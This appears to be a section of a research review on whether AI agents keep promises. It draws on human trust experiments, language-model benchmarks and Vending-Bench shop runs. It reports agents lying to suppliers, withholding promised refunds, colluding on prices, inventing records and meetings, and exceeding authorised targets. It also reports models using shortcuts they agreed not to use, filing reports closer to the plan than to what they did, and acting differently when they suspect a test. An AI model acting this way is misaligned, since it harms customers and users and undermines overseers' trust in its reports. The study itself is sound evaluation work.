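PM-Bench makes some parts of keeping a promise easier than they would be in Alice's office. The simulator calls the model at every step, so the model never has to arrange to be called again on Friday, and the menu shows it the action it might have forgotten. Most of the published scores also come from the same simulated week, so a memory system could score well because it happens to suit that week. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) reduces this risk by averaging scores over 30 random seeds. None of these tests gives the model an incentive to break its word, so a good score is not evidence that it would keep its word if it had one.

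*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over a longer period. The benchmark has eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 problems in areas such as insurance, work and housing. Most of the agents started a new conversation each day and carried forward only their notes, the events they had chosen to watch for, and feedback, although they could look up older records. Nobody told the agents what the problems were, so they had to notice, for instance, that an insurer had listed a paid premium as outstanding, get permission to act, and settle the matter before a deadline.

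Success rates ranged from 23.6% for Grok to 61.6% for Astra, which ran in a different software setup from the other five systems. Missing information was the most common cause of failure, but in 35.5% of the failures where the researchers could check the agent's final input before the deadline, that input still contained the key facts. Grok identified 289 problems correctly and in time, but in 128 of those cases it never took an action that met the requirements.

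Notes could make matters worse. One agent recorded a rejected request as an instruction to wait for another record, although the rejection included no such instruction, and it was still waiting days later. Alice's report could be delayed in the same way if Monday's session wrote "wait for finance to approve" in the commitment record when nobody had asked for approval. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents a note that wrongly forbade them to contact someone. Once the researchers corrected the note, the agents resumed inquiries that the rules allowed.

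Reminders to act had a more limited effect. They could restart a stalled task, but sometimes too late to finish the remaining steps by the deadline. If Alice's report really needs approval from finance, a reminder at five on Friday may get the assistant to ask for it, but the approval probably won't come in time to send the report by six.

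## Experiments on promises that could have been kept

An assistant that can send Alice her report and has a record of its promise may still not send it. A more rewarding task might come up on Friday, or a colleague might tell it not to bother. Economists studied the first kind of case in people long before anyone tested language models, and their experiments show how to measure whether a promise changes what someone does.

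### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had pairs of students in California play a game about trust. Player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or go in and leave the decision to player B. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets only $10, but A gets $12 unless the die shows a one. If A ends up with nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one, so B can secretly break a promise to roll.

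A purely selfish B would never roll, whatever B had said beforehand. But when Bs could first send A a note in their own words, many promised to roll, and these promises went with a large rise in cooperation. Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting other people down. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average. Let τ be how likely B thinks A considers it that B will roll, and let γ be B's sensitivity to guilt. If B doesn't roll, A falls short of what A expected by 10τ dollars, so B will roll if

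14 − 10γτ < 10

If B thinks A puts the chance at 40%, B rolls only if γ is above 1. At 80%, B rolls if γ is above 0.5. A promise that raises A's expectations can therefore make B roll even if B doesn't care about promises as such. This is close to Scanlon's account of why promises bind.

The students might also have been trying to look good to the researchers. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this by repeating the experiment under a double-blind procedure and got statistically indistinguishable results.

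A harder problem is that A expects more when B has made a promise, so the experiment can't show whether the promise or the expectation moves B. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two by switching partners. 192 students in Germany chatted in pairs before they knew which of them would decide. Chance then picked a decider in each pair, and half of the deciders got a new partner, who had been chatting with somebody else. Each decider chose between keeping 14 euros and rolling the die on much the same terms as before. The deciders knew about the switch and could read their new partner's chat, but the partners never knew whether a switch had happened. A new partner who had received a promise therefore expected as much as an original partner who had received one. The table shows how often the deciders rolled.

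| | Same partner | New partner, promised a roll by someone else | New partner, promised nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider had promised to roll | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Decider had not promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Deciders who had promised were about 20 points more likely to roll, but only for the person they had promised. Somebody else's promise made almost no difference. The deciders' guesses about what their partners expected hardly differed between the first two columns, so guilt about disappointing them can't explain the gap between 73% and 54%. People seem to care about keeping their own word. The comparison along the top row is stronger evidence than the one down the first column, because chance decided who switched partners, whereas people who make promises may already be more cooperative.

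Who words a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and the players behaved much as they did when they couldn't send messages. This is a reason to be cautious about the experiments on language models, because the researchers supplied the promise in two of the three.

### Announcements the models did not make

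In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play six games for three to five players. In one game, players decide how many fish to take from a shared lake. In another, they split a restaurant bill equally and choose between a cheap dish and an expensive one. Each player first announces a choice in public and then makes the real choice in private. On average, the models' real choices differed from their announced ones in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

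Shi and colleagues sort these deviations by whom they help, assuming that the other players do as they announced. The percentages show how often models made each kind of deviation when the game allowed it:

- A win-win deviation benefits the model without harming the group (72.9%).
- A selfish deviation benefits the model at the group's expense (38.4%).
- An altruistic deviation helps the group and brings the model no gain (27.7%).
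- A sabotaging deviation helps neither (19.3%).

It is odd to call the first kind a broken promise in the ordinary sense. In one scenario, three players share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total, leaving them all with nothing. The model has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each, so the lake collapses if all three keep their word. If the model takes one fish instead, everyone keeps their catch. Shi and colleagues count this as a lie, but the other players would probably be grateful for it. The selfish rate is a better guide to whether a model would let Alice down for its own benefit.

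Even the 56.6% rate has a weakness, because the models never made the announcements themselves. The prompt supplied what each model had "publicly announced", listed the others' announcements, and gave the model the goal of maximising its payout. No model played the same games without an announcement, so the 56.6% has no baseline.

For some of the games, though, we can work out how often an agent would deviate if it ignored its announcement and looked only at the payoffs. In the restaurant game, the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds at most $2 to the diner's share of the bill, so this agent would always order it. The announced dish is the cheap one in half of the scenarios, so the agent would deviate 50% of the time. In a third game, players have five tokens each and can put any number of them into a common pot. A player gets back at most half of every token contributed,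 so the agent would always contribute nothing. The announced contributions are spread evenly from zero to five, so it would deviate in five scenarios out of six, or 83%.

GPT-5 deviated in exactly 50% of the restaurant scenarios and 83% of the token scenarios, at every group size. Its announcements apparently had no effect on its choices in those games. But we can't tell whether GPT-5 would treat promises it wrote itself as lightly, or whether it just followed the instruction to maximise its payout and ignored an announcement it hadn't written.

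Not every model ignored the announcements. In the token game, Qwen3-30B's usual choice matched its announced contribution in every scenario, whether that was none of its tokens or all five. A model that was always greedy or always generous would not have matched both, so the assigned announcement must have influenced its choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deviated in 42% to 49% of the token scenarios, also well below 83%.

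Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so every model would face the same opportunities. They argue that a model that deviates from an assigned commitment would probably also deviate from one it chose itself. The experiments with people suggest otherwise, since Vanberg's deciders kept their own promises much more often than they kept somebody else's. A model that chose its own announcement might also announce what it already planned to do, which would lower the rate of deviation without making the model more faithful.

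However, an assigned announcement may be more realistic for an AI agent than for a person. An agent that learns on Friday, from a stored note, that it made a promise on Monday is like the model in the experiment, because it has no other trace of having promised. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about promises handed from one session to another than about promises a model has just made. GPT-5's results would then be a warning that an agent may give little weight to a bare note saying "you promised Alice the report" when it is also instructed to maximise something else.

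The study also looked at whether models recognised that they were going back on an announcement. GPT-5.1 read the short explanation that accompanied each of 20,428 deviations and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the explanation never mentions the announcement, 2 means it mentions the announcement but not the change, 3 means it acknowledges the change in neutral words such as "reconsidering", and 4 means it uses words such as "lie" or "break promise". A score of 5 means it gives strategic reasoning, for example that the choice is private.

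Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models broke promises without expressing any awareness of it, but their counts support a weaker claim. Scores of 1 and 2 make up about 54% of all deviations, but they are a majority for only four of the nine models. The share is 89% for GPT-5-nano and 21% for Qwen3-235B. An explanation that doesn't mention the announcement is also weak evidence that the model overlooked it, because the prompt asked for only "brief reasoning". In one published example, Qwen3-30B announced that it would catch no fish and then caught five, although it argued in its explanation for keeping its word. Some of the recorded deviations may therefore be errors in how the model gave its answer.

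Still, a monitor that searches a model's explanations for words like "lie" and "betray" would miss most of these broken promises.

### When somebody else cancels the promise

A model in a game has a reason to break its word, but an office assistant is more likely to face a colleague who says that a promised report is no longer needed. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify who is entitled to cancel a promise. Several members of the team also worked on the study of empty commitments.

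The tests take place in a simulated office chat. A team member asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the assistant says it will. The researchers wrote this reply so that it would be the same in every test. After some unrelated chat, someone may try to cancel. This can be the promisee, a person she has named to decide for her, her manager, another colleague or a bot. The speaker may cancel directly, hint at it, pass on a report that the promisee has cancelled, or claim that the task has become impossible. In another case, the promisee cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead after all. Later, a software message shows that the condition holds, and the researchers record what the assistant does.

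There are 15 such cases, including one in which nobody cancels. Combined with eight kinds of task, three wordings, a short or long wait, and instructions with or without a rule about who may cancel, they make 1,440 episodes. The published results cover 1,080 of these, because they exclude the two kinds of task that the researchers used to develop the test.

An assistant can mistakenly carry out a promise after someone with standing to cancel it has done so, or drop a promise without asking the promisee because someone without that standing told it to. A test has to measure both mistakes, because an assistant could avoid the first by dropping every promise or the second by never dropping any. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the rule and then with it.

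| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise | Dropped a promise on an invalid cancellation | Handled the case fully correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, 62% | 18%, 13% | 32%, 44% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53%, 43% | 19%, 5% | 36%, 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32%, 25% | 61%, 56% | 25%, 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21%, 49% | 58%, 24% | 29%, 49% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4%, 8% | 64%, 21% | 35%, 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0%, 0% | 28%, 1% | 50%, 81% |

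Forgetting accounts for part of the middle column. Without the rule, Llama dropped 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, so its 61% is weak evidence about whom it obeys. Qwen3.8-27B dropped 31% of them. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% came entirely from one badly designed task, which asked the assistant to post an announcement without giving it the text. The model sensibly asked for the text but never got it.

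Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly made the first mistake. When the promisee cancelled directly, Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 69% of runs. It typically replied that it wouldn't book the room, then booked it a few turns later when the agenda became final. The rule barely helped, because the model had lost track of the cancellation rather than disputing her right to cancel.

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never did this, but without the rule in their instructions they were too quick to obey other people. They dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when a colleague of equal rank told them to, and in 97% and 100% when the manager did. Wei and colleagues don't count obeying the manager as a mistake, because it is debatable whether a manager may cancel the promise without a rule, but a colleague of equal rank plainly may not. With the rule, both models usually checked with the promisee instead.

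GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful when the message left room for doubt. Without the rule, it asked the promisee in 92% of runs after a colleague's hint and in 89% after a colleague's second-hand report. It never asked when the second-hand report came from the promisee's manager, who could also be mistaken about what she wants.

Most models also let a bystander revive a cancelled promise. When the promisee had cancelled and a colleague said to go ahead anyway, five of the six models followed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs without the rule. Some acted at once, before the promise's original condition was met. The sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, followed the colleague in only 8% of runs.

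To find out what the models were missing, the researchers gave them guidance piece by piece instead of the full rule. They first told the models that a promise belongs to the person who received it, and that only she or someone she names can release the assistant. This cut invalid releases from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises.

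Next they showed the models an accurate record of the promise and the person it was owed to. This reduced invalid releases further but made three models more likely to carry out cancelled promises, including Gemma, whose rate rose from 53% to 74%. The record still listed the promise as open after that person had cancelled it, and the model acted on the record. When the researchers added a line that changed to "released" after a valid cancellation, Gemma's rate fell to 32% and GPT-6 Luna's fell from 37% to 3%. An operator that stores Alice's name and the word "report" but never updates the entry could therefore make its assistant worse at handling cancellations.

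In real use, nobody supplies such a record, so Wei and colleagues gave five of the models tools to keep their own. Without the rule, keeping this record nearly eliminated the first mistake, carrying out cancelled promises, in most of them. The rate fell from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma, and from 21% to zero for GPT-6 Luna. Only Llama's rate changed little, from 32% to 24%, although it recorded almost every valid cancellation.

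The record also made the second mistake more common. The models recorded 42% to 85% of the invalid cancellations as valid, then acted on those entries. Gemma's rate of invalid release rose from 11% to 55%, after subtracting promises it would have dropped anyway. The record and the rule worked best together. With both, GPT-6 Luna got 83% of cases fully right, up from 49% with the rule alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, which could be due to chance.

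These results depend on two kinds of help that an assistant might not get. The researchers wrote the first entry in the record, so the models never had to notice that they had made a promise. Software displayed the record after every message, so the models never had to look it up. The tests of prospective memory showed that models often fail at both tasks. The chat was also scripted, and only the promisee answered questions.

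Wei and colleagues also let two of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, reason at length before acting. Gemma then carried out 9% of cancelled promises, down from 53%, but without the rule its rate of invalid release rose from 11% to 46%. Reasoning seems to help a model keep track of what people have said, but not determine who can release it from a promise. An operator has to specify that, which the rule did in one paragraph.

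### Agreeing to a method and using another

An assistant can also deliver the promised result but break its promise about how to produce it. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to open each region's file separately, because a summary tool missed an error last month. The assistant agrees, but then runs the summary tool on all the files instead and sends her a report that looks fine.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing what models said with their tool-call logs. The gap is the share of sessions in which a model says it will follow the procedure minus the share in which it follows it. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files and could read them one at a time or use a batch tool. With the default wording, no model read the files individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read them individually in all ten of its sessions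 but used the batch tool every time.

These figures are less robust than they look. Shin describes the default wording only as "check these files", so it's unclear whether those sessions included the instruction to read each file separately. If they didn't, using the batch tool broke no instruction. The results also changed a lot with the wording. When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small read 90% to 100% of the files individually, while GPT-4o still read none that way. Mentioning an urgent deadline, which is if anything a reason to hurry, raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate of individual reading from 0% to 100%.

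Each combination of model and wording had only ten sessions. A model that followed the procedure in a quarter of sessions would have about a 6% chance of failing in all ten. The 60 sessions together are good evidence that these models rarely read files one by one under that wording, but much weaker evidence about any single model.

The more interesting finding is how much the result depended on the task:

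| Procedure | Average compliance, six models |
|---|---|
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |
| Report findings after each file before going on | 63% |
| Compare three sources, reading each individually | 20% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read each file individually | 0% |

Shin thinks the models follow procedures that their training rewarded. Human raters like explanations, so models learn to give reasons, but the raters can't see whether a model masked the names in a file before analysing it. This is plausible, but Shin never varied how the models were trained, and the tasks differ in other ways, such as the number of steps and the tools available. Having a batch tool available explains part of the pattern, since individual reading rose from 0% to about 75% on average when Shin removed it. It can't explain the masking result, because that task had no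 batch tool.

The first of Shin's two theorems is meant to show that a gap between words and actions is inevitable if training rewards only text. Shin correctly argues that a model that says "I read every file" earns the same reward whether it read them one by one or all at once, so training gives it no reason to prefer the method it promised. But training gives it no reason to prefer the shortcut either. To derive a gap, the proof has to assume that models favour whatever takes less effort, which Shin doesn't prove. Shin acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover training that rewards the tool calls themselves.

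According to the second theorem, nobody can detect the gap from text alone. The theorem relies on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory: analysing a message can't extract information the message doesn't contain. But to conclude that the text reveals nothing, Shin assumes that whatever part of the behaviour the text doesn't predict is statistically independent of the text. That comes close to assuming the conclusion. In practice, text can contain clues. For example, the researcher had planted errors in the files, and a report that lists them all is some evidence that the assistant read carefully.

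In an accompanying test, nine volunteers read the text from 29 sessions without seeing the logs. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. Guessing at random among the three labels would have recognised about five, so the volunteers may have been too suspicious. Language models that read the same text labelled 40% to 53% of the sessions correctly on average, somewhat better than guessing. This suggests that reading the text is a poor but not useless way to check whether a model followed a procedure. If Alice cares how the assistant prepares her report, she or the operator should look at the log.

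Asking again may also help. In 30 sessions under the default wording, a single message correcting the model made it follow the procedure every time. This is encouraging, but someone has to notice the problem before they can correct it.

### What counts as a broken promise

The rates in these studies can't be ranked against one another, because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | Source of the promise | Counted as a failure | Recognised excuses |
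|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg | The players' own chat | Not rolling after promising to | None |
| Shi and colleagues | Assigned by the researchers | Any choice other than the announced one | None, even if the change helps everyone |
| Wei and colleagues | Written by the researchers | Dropping a promise still owed, or carrying out a cancelled one | A valid release, or proof that the task is impossible |
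| Shin | The model's own agreement | Using another method than the agreed one | None, even if the result is correct |

Suppose Alice writes on Thursday that she no longer needs the report, and the assistant sends nothing. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, this would be a lie, because the assistant didn't do what it announced. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, sending nothing is the right response and sending the report would be a mistake. The moral theories of promising all support Wei and colleagues' definition here.

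Shin's definition is the strictest about how the assistant does the work. If Alice asked for separate checks to catch errors, she can fairly complain when the assistant skips them, even if the figures are right. But if she mentioned a method in passing and only wanted the figures, it would be harsh to say the assistant broke its word.

Shin tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and Shi and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since retired. Their percentages are weak evidence about the assistants people use now. Only Wei and colleagues included models from late 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than the rest, but it still obeyed the wrong person in most runs when a colleague cancelled directly and no rule forbade it. Of two Qwen models that differ mainly in size, the larger carried out almost no cancelled promises but was far more likely than the smaller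 to drop valid ones. A newer or larger model may therefore fail differently rather than less.

Shin's study comes closest to an ordinary broken promise, since the models gave their own word and had an easier option than keeping it. But the chance to break it came within minutes, in the same session and with the user's instruction still in view. By contrast, an assistant that promises Alice on Monday that it will send a report by Friday has days to find a reason not to.

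## Kept and broken agreements in long-running agents

An agent that runs for weeks makes promises that nobody scripted, and it can later forget them or change its mind. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, have published accounts of several such runs, some in real shops and others in simulations.

### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. Under its instructions, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, owned the business and had to make a profit. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and took requests over Slack, while staff from Andon Labs filled the fridge. The shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes.

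On March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and then began to act as if it were human. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their goods "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Tang and colleagues would call this an empty commitment, since a program can't carry anything. Their simplest remedy, stating the facts, might not have helped, because the instructions already described Claudius as a digital agent that needed humans for physical work.

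After employees objected, Claudius recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. This is more worrying than its claim that it would wear a blazer, because an agent that relies on notes can't easily tell an invented entry from a true one. If it invented the entry "Alice no longer needs the report", she wouldn't get the report.

Claudius also failed to stick to its own plans. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers worked there. Claudius accepted the point and announced that it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days. It had announced a decision rather than made a promise, and the customers affected were probably pleased, but the same weakness would make its promises unreliable. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too quick to grant whatever the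 latest customer wanted, and suggests giving it software to track its dealings with each customer.

Andon Labs later installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025), which covers six models and more than 500 users, found that agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders. Most apologised and corrected themselves when challenged. The company thinks the agents had usually lost the right information from their context or forgotten to check it with a tool, though it admits that deception is hard to tell from forgetfulness.

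In one case that looked more deliberate, an agent running on GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it filled Amazon shopping carts with a script. It had no such script, but when he pressed it, it made up a name and a list of inputs for one. It then promised to stop using the script to fill carts. Because the script didn't exist, the agent could hardly break that promise, yet a simple tally of kept promises would count it as a success.

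A Claude Sonnet 4 agent got into more expensive trouble when it ran a Happy Hour at which everything cost a dollar. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. When someone asked whether the business could afford this, the agent estimated that the orders would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled orders.

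Hardly anyone would say that the operator owed the first customer a Cybertruck, because the customer can't have seriously expected one. Somebody who ordered a bag of sweets for a dollar had a better claim, since shops do sell sweets at a loss. The agent was right to consult the operator, which would have had to pay, but the agent should have sorted the believable orders from the absurd ones before cancelling any.

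A controlled test would probably have missed all of this, because researchers write the requests in advance and decide what can go wrong. But we can't estimate from these shops how often agents make such promises in ordinary work, because on most days several customers at each site tried to trick the agent, and Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help the businesses.

### A simulated year

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine over a long period. Even the best models failed in some runs, often because they forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. Some went into "meltdown" loops and rarely recovered. The failures weren't clearly connected to when the context window filled up, so lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

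The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

By 2026, models were forgetting less but scheming more. The business magazine Inc. reported that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that the customer, Bonnie, never got her money. The model clearly broke a promise. It had made the promise in its own words and could easily have kept it, and its only reason for breaking it was to save $3.50.

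The table covers later models. The balances are averages over five or six solo runs, while most dealings with rivals took place in the Arena.

| Model, month of report in 2026 | Average final balance | Agreements with rivals | Dealings with suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | $8,018 | Colluded on prices | Withheld a promised refund, lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Much less than Opus 4.7 | Colluded, but less often | No deception found |
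| Claude Fable 5, June | Less than Opus 4.7 | Started every cartel in five Arena games | Lied to a supplier about a rival's quote |
| Claude Opus 5, July | $11,182 | Colluded in all six Arena games, broke 11 truces | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | $9,235 | Never colluded | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | $14,428 | Never colluded | Lied to suppliers, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
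| Grok 4.7, September | $10,537 | Never colluded, but lied to rivals | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds |

The details in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggest that Opus 4.8 earned less because it ran the business poorly, not because it was honest. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, paid honest ones roughly twice as much for their goods, and often left its machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, including one called "endgame_plan" and another "ENDGAME_PLAN". An agent that records its promises in files like these may update one copy and act on the other.

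Opus 4.8 did better when testers lowered its reasoning effort. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the context window faster, so the software had to summarise the history more than twice as often and the model lost track of things sooner. If so, memory limits matter more for this model than Petersson's results suggested for earlier ones.

The evidence that Fable 5 relapsed is fairly weak. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) supplements the five Arena games with other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to make deals, although a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

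In its reasoning, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered passing it off as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. The testers speculate that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm.

### Truces that nobody should have kept

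In the most widely reported figures, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch. The truces were largely agreements not to compete on price, so these counts are not a direct measure of faithlessness.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch story, describes a price agreement among three models that were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. One of the models, Sol, persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15. Once they had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 sold no water the next day.

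Each model has a financial incentive to break the deal. Suppose tourists buy 30 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three models keep the deal, each sells ten bottles at a profit of 65 cents per bottle and makes $6.50 a day. If one model undercuts the others by a cent, it sells all 30 at a profit of 64 cents per bottle and makes $19.20.

Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it because it considered Sol's conduct competition rather than fraud. Opus 5 then lowered its own price to $2.14. Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified for breaking the agreement.

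Most people would say that Sol had lost any right to complain. Neither model had a duty to the other to keep a price-fixing deal, since the purpose of such a deal is to overcharge customers. Sol was wrong to propose a cartel and, if it planned to undercut the others all along, to get the deal by deceit. A count of broken truces includes neither wrong. It may also record two breaches, one by each model, although Opus 5 was only responding to Sol's earlier breach.

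Keeping an agreement to collude can be worse than breaking it. Opus 4.8 joined one cartel, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and later noted with satisfaction that "the collusion held perfectly". It would get full marks on a test that rewarded kept agreements, but its customers would have been better off if it had cheated. Opus 5.5 has the best record with rivals because it never agreed to collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it considered collusion about thirty times and turned it down every time.

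The counts of broken truces also don't show how many truces each model made. A model that broke eleven of forty would have a better record than one that broke two of three. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, so it may have broken more truces partly because it made more of them.

Refunds are a fairer test, because the customers had done nothing wrong. Across the six Arena games, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty. But according to TechFeed, it didn't promise refunds and then fail to pay them, as Opus 4.6 had. Opus 5 therefore treated customers badly without breaking a promise to them, and those whose complaints it ignored at least knew to look elsewhere.

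In September, GPT-6 Sol said it would withdraw some stock but kept selling it, which is closer to what Opus 4.6 did. Opus 5.5 instead got out of its agreements by misleading suppliers about terms they had already settled. A record that both sides can read would make that harder. Private notes can make things worse, as when Grok 4.7 wrote down, for future use, a policy of not telling suppliers when they had sent a shipment twice.

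Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 met this standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the old one had charged the lower amounts. The same rule would work for promises. If the promise to Bonnie had dropped out of the context, Opus 4.6 would simply have forgotten the refund, but it had thought about the refund and decided against it.

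### Profit, and the suspicion of a test

Vending-Bench gives a model little reason to behave decently. Opus 4.6 had instructions in its prompt to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, according to Claude World. In the July games the models could email a management address, but every email got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because models with the same goal behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Sol paid its refunds and still won. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. The savings from withholding refunds were also tiny compared with what an agent could earn honestly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's total.

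These runs don't show how the models would act under ordinary instructions. Vanberg could show that promises changed what people did because the experiment randomly determined who faced the person they had made a promise to. In Vending-Bench, a model's promises, notes and opportunities to cheat all develop together, and nobody has repeated the year with one of them changed. An easy first step would be to add a sentence to the instructions such as "honour your agreements with customers". TechRepublic mentions another benchmark, on AI managers, in which an explicit rule against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

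An agent can also exceed its agreed limits to meet a difficult goal. If the supplier's data are late, the assistant might keep its word to Alice by breaking into the supplier's server. After a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went outside their authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Together with Sol's handling of refunds, this result suggests that a model can be dependable towards customers and still careless about its limits.

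Many models also suspect that the customers aren't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 seems to have avoided some deals because it feared that the simulation would punish it. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, knew the benchmark well enough to recall how the published paper modelled demand. The model thought that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders and finished twelfth.

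This weakens the evidence in both directions. A model may cheat because it believes nobody will get hurt, or behave well because it believes it is being graded. Alice is still at risk, since an assistant sees only her text. If it mistook her request for part of a test, it might treat her as Fable 5 proposed to treat its customers.

The agents that ran real shops in 2025 gave away too much, and practically all the deception that Andon Labs found consisted of making things up to please people. The simulated agents of 2026 kept too much for themselves. But they were also newer models, trained differently and competing for profit, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the absence of real people.

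A newer project may help to separate these explanations. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up businesses and run them for profit in the real world. Two of the businesses, Translated by Tomorrow and Same Day Funeral Programs, promise a delivery time in their names. By early December 2026 they had three sales between them, and both had lost money. That is too few sales to judge whether they deliver on time, but a late funeral programme would harm a real family, unlike an unpaid refund in a simulation.

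### Plans, actions and reports

Much of what office agents do is harder to see than a shop's failure to deliver goods, and people often rely on the agent's own report of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares what agents planned, what they did and what they wrote afterwards. The agents abandoned about a quarter of their stated steps. Humans were no more likely to step in after an agent departed from its plan, so most of these changes were probably harmless.

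That fits the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's argument that people use plans as a resource and work out the details as they go. It also fits the logic of strategies, in which an agent that drops a step breaks no promise unless it had promised that step.

The agents' reports are more troubling, because they were less accurate when the agents had departed from their plans. Reports from agents that had followed their plans matched what they did, but the others gave an order of events closer to the plan than to the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* does not treat this as proof that the agents intended to deceive or were wrong about the final result. An agent could deliver correct figures and still give a misleading account of how it got them.

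This matters most to Alice when she has asked for a particular method, such as checking each region's file separately. If the assistant skipped some files but based its report on the plan, she would think it had checked them all and have no reason to correct it. In Friday's session, the assistant could also read Wednesday's report and mistake a skipped step for a finished one.

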